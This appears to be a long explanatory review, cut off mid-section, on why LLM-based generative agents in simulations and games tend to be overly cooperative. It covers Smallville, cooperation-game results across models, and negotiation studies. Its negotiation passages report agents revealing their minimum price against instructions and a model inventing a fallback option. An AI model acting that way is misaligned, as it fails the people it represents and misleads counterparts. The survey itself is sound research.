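# Why generative agents in simulations tend to be too cooperative, and whether that is a limitation or a safety feature

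## What are generative agents, and when are they too cooperative?

A generative agent is a simulated character whose words and actions come from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model receives a written description of the character (the persona) and a record of what has happened to it so far, then produces what the character says or does next. Researchers place these agents together in simulated towns, games, debates and markets. Some want a cheap substitute for human subjects in social science, others want believable characters for games, and others want to see how AI systems behave with each other.

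These agents are often more cooperative than the people they represent would be. They accept each other's suggestions, keep their conversations polite and come round to each other's opinions. The usual suspected cause is the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. A 2023 study first raised this suspicion and also introduced the standard design for the agents.

### How a generative agent works

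In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues built Smallville, a small town in the style of the game The Sims, and filled it with 25 characters. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on when agents may legitimately break rules, calls their design the foundational architecture. The characters ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of the model then behind ChatGPT. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so for a character to persist, software around the model has to store text and feed it back in.

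Each agent starts with a persona, which the researchers wrote as a single paragraph. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, names his wife and son, and lists what he thinks of the neighbours. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as a memory.

Those phrases are the first entries in the memory stream, a running list of what the character has perceived, done and concluded. Each entry is a plain English sentence, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries", stored with the times it was created and last used.

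The list soon outgrows what the model can read at once, so a retrieval step picks the entries that matter now:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The software multiplies a memory's recency score by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the memory, which leaves about 89% after a day. The language model rates the importance of each new memory as a whole number from 1 to 10; it gave a 2 to cleaning up a room and an 8 to asking a crush on a date. To score relevance, the software converts the memory and the current situation into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. It then rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, weights them equally, and gives the model the highest-scoring memories.

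The agent reflects when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day. The software gives the model the 100 latest entries in the agent's memory stream and prompts it for questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question and prompts the model for conclusions. One conclusion was that Klaus Mueller, a student, is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The software adds the conclusions to the memory stream, so later reflections can build on them.

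Planning keeps the character's behavior coherent over a day. Without a plan, Klaus would have lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one. The model first writes the day in five to eight broad chunks, then breaks these into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. In the last step, action, the character perceives its surroundings at each tick of the game clock, and the model determines whether it should continue the plan or react. If the reaction is a conversation, the model writes each line from what the speaker remembers about the other character and what the two have said so far.

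Almost every step in this design is a request to the same language model. If that model tends to be agreeable, the tendency can shape a character's conclusions, plans and dialogue, which the character may later recall as part of its past. Park and colleagues expected agents to inherit the underlying model's flaws. They also warned that verbs such as "decides", when applied to the characters, are shorthand and don't imply genuine agency. The design has lasted. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) still describes agents in terms of planning, memory retrieval, reflection and action selection.

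### From base model to assistant

*From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers who are not engineers, starts with pre-training. Developers train a model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and the model learns the statistical patterns of the language. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because questions often appear in lists in its training text, as they do on exam papers.

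Developers then train the model further. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, they show it example requests with good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare several answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually does this through a second model that learns to predict the ratings, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A model that has been through instruction tuning, and usually preference training as well, is called a post-trained model, or an "aligned model" in some papers.

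Writers use these terms loosely. Park and colleagues suspected that "instruction tuning" made their agents too cooperative, but they cited a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which covers both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their phrase probably covers both as well. Some researchers now apply the same kinds of training to the agents themselves. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* reports 57,000 human annotations of agents' intermediate decisions, followed by supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The agents' behaviour became "more socially effective", which may or may not mean more agreeable.

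### What happened in Smallville

The simulation ran 25 agents for two simulated days and cost thousands of dollars. The researchers planted the news that Sam Moore wanted to run for mayor and that Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, wanted to give a Valentine's Day party there. The agents spread the news themselves. By the end, eight of them knew about Sam's candidacy and thirteen, including Isabella, knew about the party.

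Most of the paper is about how well this worked. The remark about cooperation comes late, in a list of errors. Other agents suggested ideas for Isabella's party, including a Shakespearean reading and a professional networking event. The ideas did not fit her interests or character, but she "rarely said no". When later asked whether she liked English literature, she replied, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" Park and colleagues took this as a sign that other agents' interests had shaped hers. They also noticed that Mei Lin often greeted her husband, John, formally, asked politely about his day and ended with "It was good talking to you as always."

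They wrote of "possible effects of instruction tuning", which "seemed" to make the agents more polite and cooperative, but they didn't test this. Every agent used the same post-trained model, with no base model playing the same characters for comparison, and they left contrasting different models to future work. The founding observation therefore rests on a reading of one town's transcripts, and its explanation is a plausible guess. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, complain that most published findings about agent societies are anecdotes from a single run, and they count Smallville's among the single-run results.

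At least two other things in Smallville could explain why Isabella was so agreeable. One is the personas, because the researchers wrote the characters as nice people. John loves to help, and his son Eddy is "friendly, outgoing, hospitable". Judging by her memories, Isabella is passionate about making people feel welcome and included. A hostess like that would be slow to turn down a guest's idea, whatever training her model had received.

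The other is the memory design. In this architecture, the persona is the oldest entries in the memory stream, and the software regularly rewrites each character's summary from whichever memories it retrieves. Park and colleagues say that a character's summary and behaviour will change as new records accumulate. An agent who has spent two days hearing about Shakespeare has those conversations in her memory, whether or not she was too polite to object. Similarly, when Klaus was asked what inspired him most, he named local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature, which are far from the gentrification research that fills his other answers.

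Alisch and colleagues measured how strong this pull can be in a town of fifty agents running on a 2026 model, Qwen3.5. They gave ordinary agents the memories of one strongly authoritarian character without changing their personas, and also made the reverse swap. On personality questions, the transplanted memories moved the recipient's answers about 60% of the way towards the donor's, slightly farther than a transplanted persona did. All twenty pairings used the same authoritarian character, so the figure may not hold for milder ones. Still, it makes Isabella's taste for literature rather weak evidence about training. Her failure to say no is better evidence, because memory alone does not explain why she accepted the first few ideas.

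Not everyone in Smallville was agreeable. Tom Moreno told Isabella that he did not like Sam Moore and thought him out of touch with the community. In another conversation, Tom told Sam that Sam's candidacy was "great news". The two conversations are illustrations and may come from different runs, but the contrast is suggestive because the model could write dislike and did so about someone who was not in the conversation.

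### Too cooperative by what standard?

"Too cooperative" is a comparison, and studies differ in what they compare with.

When agents are supposed to represent people, human data is the obvious standard for judging whether they are too cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviews fifteen comparisons of models with people in strategic games and finds one firm pair of numbers for cooperation. In a 2023 experiment by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a single round, against 37% for humans. By this standard, the model was too cooperative by 28 percentage points. However, the human figure came from earlier literature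 rather than from people playing alongside the model, a weakness that Teo finds across the field.

It also matters which human data the agents are compared with. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people in a repeated dilemma played on a network. The agents could reproduce how cooperation developed in the group, but individual agents often varied less than people do and responded differently to what their neighbours had done. A population of agents can therefore match human cooperation on average even when the individual agents don't behave like people.

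Another standard is the agent's persona. Park and colleagues applied it to Isabella, objecting that the party ideas did not suit her. That objection doesn't depend on how often a real café worker turns down such ideas, which no one knows. Agents often depart from their personas, but not necessarily because they yield to others. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 agents value profiles from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion study, and had them discuss contested topics in pairs. A second model judged which values each agent expressed. In the first two conversations, under the stricter of two tests, only 44% of agents on GPT-4o, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% on the small Gemma 4 model expressed their assigned values. Over all later conversations, only 2% to 6% drifted from where they had started.

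That is close to the reverse of Isabella's story, in which a character starts out as written and other agents gradually change her. The measure is coarse (two broad axes of values, scored by a machine) and would not detect a new enthusiasm for literature. But the result does show that an agent can be out of character before anyone has influenced it. The most common shift was from a balanced position towards what the survey calls survival values, which have no obvious connection with being agreeable.

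Game theory offers a third standard, the rational choice. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about the payoff defects, so by this standard any cooperation is too much, including the humans' 37%. Mixing this standard with human data causes confusion. Teo summarises the comparisons by saying that models are more fair, cooperative "or Nash-converging" than humans, where Nash refers to the choice game theory prescribes. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, more cooperation means moving away from the Nash choice. Teo also proposes that models reproduce the textbook solution of well-known games, while people add a correction that reflects their limited ability to calculate. The model's 65% cooperation rate fits this proposal poorly, because the textbook solution to the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game, is to defect.

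The same agent can be too cooperative by one standard but not by another. An agent that cooperates in 37 out of 100 rounds exactly matches the human rate in Brookins and DeBacker, but it is too cooperative by the standard of game theory. If its persona describes a ruthless trader, it is probably too cooperative for that persona as well.

### Paying, keeping the peace and conforming

The word "cooperative" also covers several different kinds of behaviour. An agent may give something up so that others gain, as in the prisoner's dilemma. It may avoid conflict in conversation, as Isabella did when she let a bad idea pass and Mei did with her politeness. Or it may conform, changing its opinions or tastes to match those of others around it. There is no strong reason to expect an agent that does more of one to do more of the others, since a polite person can still be ungenerous.

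In Smallville, twelve agents received invitations to Isabella's party and five came. The researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away. Three cited conflicts, including Rajiv, a painter who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested in the party, but had made no plan to attend on the day. An agent can express interest without changing its plan for the day, but it has to make time in that plan to attend.

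Faulty memory retrieval could produce the same gap between what the agents said and what they did, so we shouldn't read much human psychology into it. In one interview, Tom recalled that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but was not sure there was a party. People also say they would love to come and then stay at home, so without a human baseline nobody can tell whether four out of twelve is unusual. The episode does show that a count of friendly replies is a poor measure of what agents will do for each other. A study of politeness in dialogue therefore can't replace a study of cooperation that requires a sacrifice, or vice versa.

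### Stand-ins for people, or AI systems themselves

What counts as too cooperative depends on whom the agents represent. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) is about agents "used explicitly as proxies for human individuals", where the researcher wants to learn about a human group. In that case, any departure from what people would do is an error, even a pleasant one. Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville study, thinks the error will not go away by itself. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, he argues that today's leading models keep improving at problems with right answers but not at behaving like actual people. Park now runs Simile, which sells an alternative, so he has an interest in the claim.

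Other projects study the agents themselves. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026), an outside observer's account of the AI Village, describes 27 agents that work eight hours a day on goals such as opening merchandise stores or reducing global poverty. Fortune (2026) reported on simulated towns that the company Emergence used to see how different AI models behave over long periods. The agents in such projects don't stand in for humans, so the question is whether their conduct is good for the people who will rely on these systems, not whether it accurately matches human behavior.

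An agent that never says no is an inaccurate simulation of a café worker in a sociologist's model of a small town. If a product negotiates with other companies' agents on a customer's behalf, never saying no is how the product actually behaves, which may reassure the other side and cost the customer money.

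## Do agents cooperate more than people in games with payoffs?

Small and older models usually cooperate more than people do. Newer models vary too much to generalize. In one large set of games, one model cooperated about 70% of the time and another hardly ever did. For many agents, cooperation in these games also depends much less than it does for people on what they stand to lose and what the other players do.

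### Two standard games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

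Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, since each can reward or punish what the other did before. The best-known rule for repeated play is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A known final round weakens the reason to cooperate. Self-interested players would defect in that round because nobody can punish them afterward. Since they would defect then regardless of what happened earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

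The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player has an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier ÷ group size) × total contributions

Suppose four players start with 10 units each and the multiplier is 2. If all of them contribute everything, the pool of 40 becomes 80 and each player receives 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool of 30 becomes 60 and each player receives 15. The free-rider also keeps the original 10 units and ends with 25, while the others end with 15. Each contributed unit returns two units to the group as a whole but only half a unit to the player who gave it.

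### Early and small models

*Playing games with GPT* (2024), by Brookins and DeBacker, reports a now-dated result that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. A review, *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), traces the human figure to a meta-analysis. When GPT-3.5 had a sum of money to divide with a passive recipient, it also gave away more than people do on average, and it never kept everything, which some people do.

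Even models of that generation did not always cooperate regardless of how their opponent played. In *Nicer than Humans*, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 played 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, some more often than others. The models tended not to defect first, but they favoured cooperation only when the opponent seldom defected.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (October 2026) compared models with people more closely. They used five open models small enough to run locally, from the Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families, and copied the set-up of a 2022 experiment in which people played 100 rounds with either the same partner or changing partners. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. Their prompt called the options Blue and Yellow and never named the game. They told each model that it was a human with limited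 ability to compute optimal strategies, and that its only aim should be to maximise its own points.

People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% with changing partners, who would not be there to reciprocate. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing partners, and Falcon stayed above 87% in both. Phi cooperated only 28.0% of the time with a fixed partner, half the human rate, but 50.0% with changing partners. Llama also cooperated more with changing partners, the opposite of the human pattern.

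These gaps are large, but the design has weaknesses. In the changing-partner condition, Gao and Raffo told the model that its opponent would change, then paired it with an agent that had no memory, which is not quite what the human participants faced. Blue was also always the cooperative option and the first one in the prompt, so a model with a habit of answering "B" would look perfectly cooperative. Over-cooperation also did not hurt these agents' scores. Qwen earned 300 points with changing partners, against a human average of 157, because the agent it played with always cooperated too.

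### Newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included the number of rounds and labelled the options with neutral letters that varied at random between trials. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

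Affonso cites the same 37% for people, and an average contribution of 37.7% of the endowment in public goods games. That puts people near the middle of the models. But the 37% is for a single round, and people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Compared with the 56.1% for people with fixed partners, the four frontier Claude models (69% to 72%) are still too cooperative, Gemini 3 Flash (56.8%) cooperates about as much, and GPT-5.4 (48.4%) cooperates a little less. This comparison is rough, since those people played 100 rounds for different payoffs.

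The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other and scripted strategies, while nine frontier models played only the scripts, once per condition. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat, so its average depends heavily on how often the scripts cooperated. The difference in opponents may therefore explain part of the gap between the frontier Claude models and the cheaper ones, which cooperated about 40% of the time. It is less likely to explain GPT-5 Nano's low score, because that model almost never cooperated even in the first round and did so only 2.1% of the time after its opponent cooperated.

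The models differ even more in the last round, when cooperating can no longer bring anything in return. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round of such games, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54% through round nine, then fell to zero in round ten, below the human rate. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but acknowledges that they may simply not apply backward induction here.

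As models have improved, cooperation has risen in some model families and fallen in others. Among OpenAI's smallest models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Some models trained to reason at length free-ride more in public goods games.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) compared still newer models with people in a game about an AI development race. In each round, two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe is faster and pays more, but each Unsafe choice raises the chance that the winner loses everything. The company ahead at the end wins a large prize. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4 Nano 54%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

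Choosing Safe in this game is closer to caution than to cooperation, because two Unsafe companies earn more per round than two Safe ones. GPT-5 Nano, which hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's games, was the most restrained model in this one, at 17%. Neither result shows that the model is generally nice or nasty.

People also differed from each other far more than copies of a model did. Pham and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group similar sequences of play and found eleven patterns. The human players showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fit one of just two. GPT-5.4 Nano's average nearly matched the human average, but about half of its games fit none of the patterns.

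### Cooperating without adapting

An agent may cooperate often because it cooperates unconditionally, or because its partners cooperate and it responds in kind. Many people do the latter, which researchers call conditional cooperation. A test in which copies of one model play each other cannot distinguish the two, because two unconditional cooperators and two tit-for-tat players produce identical records in which nobody defects. Researchers have to change the stakes or the partners to see the difference.

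In October 2026, Huynh, Pham and colleagues changed both in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using five production models. In their collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

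If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, so the average payoff is 40 × (1 − p). The two payoffs are equal when p is one half. The group earns more on average by contributing nothing when the risk is lower than that, and by reaching the target when it is higher.

Groups of six copies of one model played at risks from zero to certainty. Four of the five models contributed nearly the same amount, about 20 units, at every risk above zero, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more. In the original 2008 experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90%, but in none when it was 10%. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok reached it in at least 98% of games across all risk levels, so they clearly cooperated more than people did at low risk.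 At high risk, Qwen3-235B groups reached the target less often than people did. Their agents contributed 2 units each round, but nearly all stopped in the last round, so the groups missed the target.

A very cautious player might pay the fair share even at low risk. But at zero risk there is nothing to insure against, so contributing loses the player money and helps no one. Four of the five models contributed anyway. The table gives the average contribution at zero risk, out of 40 units, under three prompts.

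| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, own cash as the only goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt stated that the group "must" reach the target but gave individual players no goal of their own. An agent that contributes 20 units may therefore be doing what it was apparently asked to do. Removing the moral language made little difference, but stating a selfish goal nearly eliminated the waste in two models and greatly reduced it in a third. Much of the apparent generosity here may come from the way these models fill in a missing goal.

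Even with the goal stated, most of the models did not adjust their contributions to the size of the risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini still contributed about 20 units at both 10% and 90% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna's contribution changed much, from 7.7 units to 20.1. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this. When Huynh and colleagues asked in separate calls which strategy paid more on average, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each risk level, yet under the original prompt they still contributed the same amount regardless of risk.

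The models did respond to partners. Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five scripted players who never contributed, making the target impossible to reach. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed for a while, then stopped almost completely once failure was certain. Qwen and Grok each contributed another 11 or 12 units after that point. Arithmetic errors may explain some of this waste, because the prompt did not show the pool's running total. The study also covers only one game, in English, played ten times per condition.

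A fixed habit can fail when different models play together. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target exactly in every game. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually stopped contributing in the last round.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) proposes a general account of such habits based on level-k theory, which ranks players by how far they think about each other. A level-0 player ignores the others, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. Teo proposes that the kind of game triggers a level the model learned in training, and that the model stays at that level for the whole game. People, by contrast, revise their expectations as they play.

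Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in a ten-round, four-player public goods game. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, whereas contributions in the matching human data fell by 0.91 tokens per round. When told the other players' average contribution, the largest model raised its own by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token in that average, much like human conditional cooperators. It also gave more when the game had no fixed end, but it generally did not give less in an announced last round.

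The flat contributions are weaker evidence for a fixed strategy than they look, because human groups usually include free-riders, who give the others a reason to cut back, and four copies of the same model may never meet one. A fixed strategy also does not explain every model's behavior. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran a three-player public goods game with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Contributions rose with the multiplier and fell over the ten rounds, as one would expect from people. Among newer models, Gemini 3 Pro suddenly defected in round ten and Claude Opus 4.6 played close to tit-for-tat, so neither cooperated at a fixed level.

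Other studies suggest that at least some agents adapt weakly to other players. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that agents responded less than people did to what others did. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that models did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but poorly in games that require two players to coordinate. In the AI race, the opponent's previous move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5 Nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was.

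### Stakes, language and wording

Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves a game strategically unchanged, so in theory it should not affect a player's choices. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this over 200,000 decisions in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Five models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

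All five models changed their behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, cooperating between 37% and 45% of the time, and Qwen3-235B stayed between 40% and 49%. GPT-5.4 Nano ranged from 44% to 68%, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 68% to 87%, and Grok 4.20 from 27% to 91%. Depending on the scale tested, a researcher could report that Grok cooperates less than people or far more. Human cooperation also shifts with the stakes, though usually modestly. The study had no human players, so it can't show how much of the models' sensitivity is unusual.

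The language of the prompt mattered too. Han and colleagues used English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and found that the most cooperative language differed from model to model. The Chinese and Arabic prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the player to maximise a reward, so differences between those languages and the others may come from the contradictory instructions rather than from culture.

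Surprisingly, Qwen cooperated more when its persona prompt said "You are selfish" than when it said "You are cooperative", by 91 percentage points at the two smallest scales and 68 points at the rest. Grok showed a smaller reversal at every scale, and all five models showed one at the smallest scales.

Han and colleagues leave the cause open, but the model may have misread the payoffs, which were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 that players should minimise. If a model treats them as points to win, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice that the researchers count as defecting becomes the cooperative one. A cooperative persona would then lead the model to "defect". In their earlier study, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake, maximising its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the payoffs were small. Some measured cooperation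 rates may therefore partly reflect how well a model understands the rules.

Pham and colleagues tested comprehension, though only in a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It recalled the rules of the AI race correctly 97.4% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the game only 22.2% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. The same model cooperated in every round of Gao and Raffo's game. That game is simpler, but the model's constant cooperation is not strong evidence that it weighed the options and preferred to cooperate. In the AI race, its behaviour also depended on the story around the rules. It never chose Unsafe under one story, but chose it up to about a third of the time under others.

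### Could the models simply recognise the game?

Teo's earlier paper suggests that models reproduce textbook solutions. This is somewhat plausible, but textbooks contain several solutions to the prisoner's dilemma. For a single round, the standard answer is to defect, and GPT-5 Nano does that in every round. For repeated play, the famous answer is tit-for-tat, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays similarly. When the final round is known, the standard lesson is to defect in it, as Gemini 3 Pro does. Recognizing the game from textbooks could explain all three behaviors, but we could not have used that explanation to predict which model would cooperate.

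Studies that disguise the game have not settled whether models recognise it and repeat a stock answer. Gao and Raffo used colours to hide the name of the prisoner's dilemma, but their prompt still listed its payoffs. Han and colleagues found that play changed with the scale of the payoffs, whereas a model repeating a stock answer should play the same way at every scale. But the largest changes came with very small payoffs, which look least like a textbook example, so the models may not have recognised the game there.

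The collective-risk game gives better evidence that recognizing the game is not the whole explanation. Neutral wording removed the game's name along with the moral language, yet most models still contributed at zero risk, which is not part of any textbook solution. A more general habit of dividing totals equally fits better, since 120 units split among six players over ten rounds is exactly 2 units per player per round. When Huynh and colleagues deleted the two phrases that hinted at an equal split, no model contributed less.

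Teo proposes paraphrasing the prompt as one way to tell how a model makes its choices. Huynh and colleagues reworded their prompt in two ways without changing the rules. Four models' average contributions barely changed, so they do not seem to depend on one familiar text. Grok 4.20's average fell from about 35 units to 21 under one of the rewordings, which removed nearly all of its excess over the fair share.

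## Do agents avoid conflict in conversation and role-play?

Agents avoid some kinds of conflict but not others. They threaten, sound angry and walk out of negotiations, and in some tests they do so more than people do. They are worse at acting selfishly, keeping a secret or refusing someone who keeps asking. Their behavior also depends heavily on how researchers set up the conversation. The same model can agree to almost everything or to fairly little, depending on whether it writes one character's lines or both.

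### One writer or two

Researchers simulate conversations in two main ways. One model can write the whole dialogue, knowing both characters' goals and secrets, or each character can be a separate agent that knows only its own goals and secrets and responds to what the other says. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) call these script mode and agents mode in *Is this the real life?*, which compares them using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both now old models.

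In one set of scenarios, a buyer and a seller haggle over an item listed on Craigslist, and each has a private target price. The characters reached a deal 94% of the time in script mode but only 30% of the time as separate agents, which tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely.

In script mode, a single writer knows both target prices and can pick one in between, but this knowledge is not enough to explain why the characters agree so easily. Zhou and colleagues tested a third mode, in which two separate agents could see each other's goals and secrets. These agents did about as well as the single writer at finding a friend in common, but they achieved their goals significantly less well when haggling. The single writer probably also has an advantage because it never has to persuade anybody and can simply write an ending in which the chair gets sold.

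Separate agents can be very polite while they disagree. In one dialogue, Naomi has been driving for five hours and wants Lena to take over, while Lena's private goal is to rest. Lena does not take over, but she thanks Naomi for driving so far and asks if there is anything else she can do to help Naomi feel less tired. The tone is as agreeable as anything in Smallville.

Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write 1,252 dialogues in script mode, fine-tuned it on them, and put it back into conversations between separate agents. The share of haggling conversations that ended in a deal rose from 30% to 93%. The agents also scored higher on achieving their goals, but Zhou and colleagues think they had picked up an agreeable style rather than negotiating skill. The fine-tuned model barely improved at finding a common friend. It had learned from the scripts to name the friend almost immediately,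 which only works if the writer already knows who the friend is.

So a model can learn to give in too easily by imitating agreeable dialogues, even if nobody rates its answers or asks it to be nice. The experiment didn't include human hagglers, so we can't tell from it which deal rate is realistic. People might well buy the chair more than 30% of the time.

The difference also matters for Smallville. In the published design, the model writes one line at a time, but Zhou and colleagues found in the project's code that the initial version used script mode for social interactions. If the published conversations came from that version, a single model wrote both the suggestions for Isabella's party and her replies to them. That would be another reason she rarely said no, unrelated to how developers trained the model.

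### Negotiating without being told to cooperate

In some studies that observe cooperation, the agents had been told to cooperate. Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, tested agents with and without that instruction in negotiations where each side had a fallback if the talks failed, known as a BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Without the instruction, the agents' success rate was 50% to 80% lower than with it, and 50% to 60% lower than human rates in past studies. Giving the agents agreeable personalities made only a marginal difference.

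These failures are not necessarily evidence against over-cooperation, because two incompetent negotiators can miss a deal that would have suited them both. The human figures also come from other experiments, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Successful deals can be misleading too, because the agents may not have needed to negotiate. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking this by comparing negotiations with a baseline in which the agents do not communicate.

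Price negotiations show more clearly who gave in. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a house sale with an asking price of $240,000. The seller could accept anything from $225,000 up, and the buyer could pay at most $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. When two copies of GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4o mini negotiated, the typical price was $225,000, the lowest the seller could accept. Two other small OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, typically settled at $226,300 and $228,500. The AI sellers often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions.

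The sellers were certainly too yielding. But the buyers were copies of the same models, and they got nearly everything. Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

offer = d + b × tanh(a × turn − c)

Here d is the price around which the offers centre, b is how far they move, a is how fast, and c is when. GPT-4.1 mini's curve as a buyer was nearly flat, which the paper treats as a sign of over-compliance. That seems backwards, because a buyer whose offers centre on $225,000 and who then pays $225,000 has conceded almost nothing.

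Which side gave in also changed with the prompt. Shah and colleagues rewrote the instructions to give one side a better fallback and more time. When the buyer had this advantage, GPT-4.1 nano settled at $235,000, the worst price for the buyer. Poor bargaining explains this pattern better than a general wish to please. The people in this study were not simply harsher than the models. Their most common approach, used in 30% of negotiations, was to listen and ask sympathetic questions, which every model did less than 5% of the time. o4-mini also invented a fallback in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

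Agents can also bargain hard. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition with over 120,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents reached deals more often, but dominant agents took more of the value in the deals they reached.

### A quarrel over a jersey

The closest comparison with human quarrels uses KODIS, a collection of role-played disputes. In the scenario, a buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one, which the seller denies. Each has posted a nasty review of the other, and they argue about a refund, the reviews and who should apologise.

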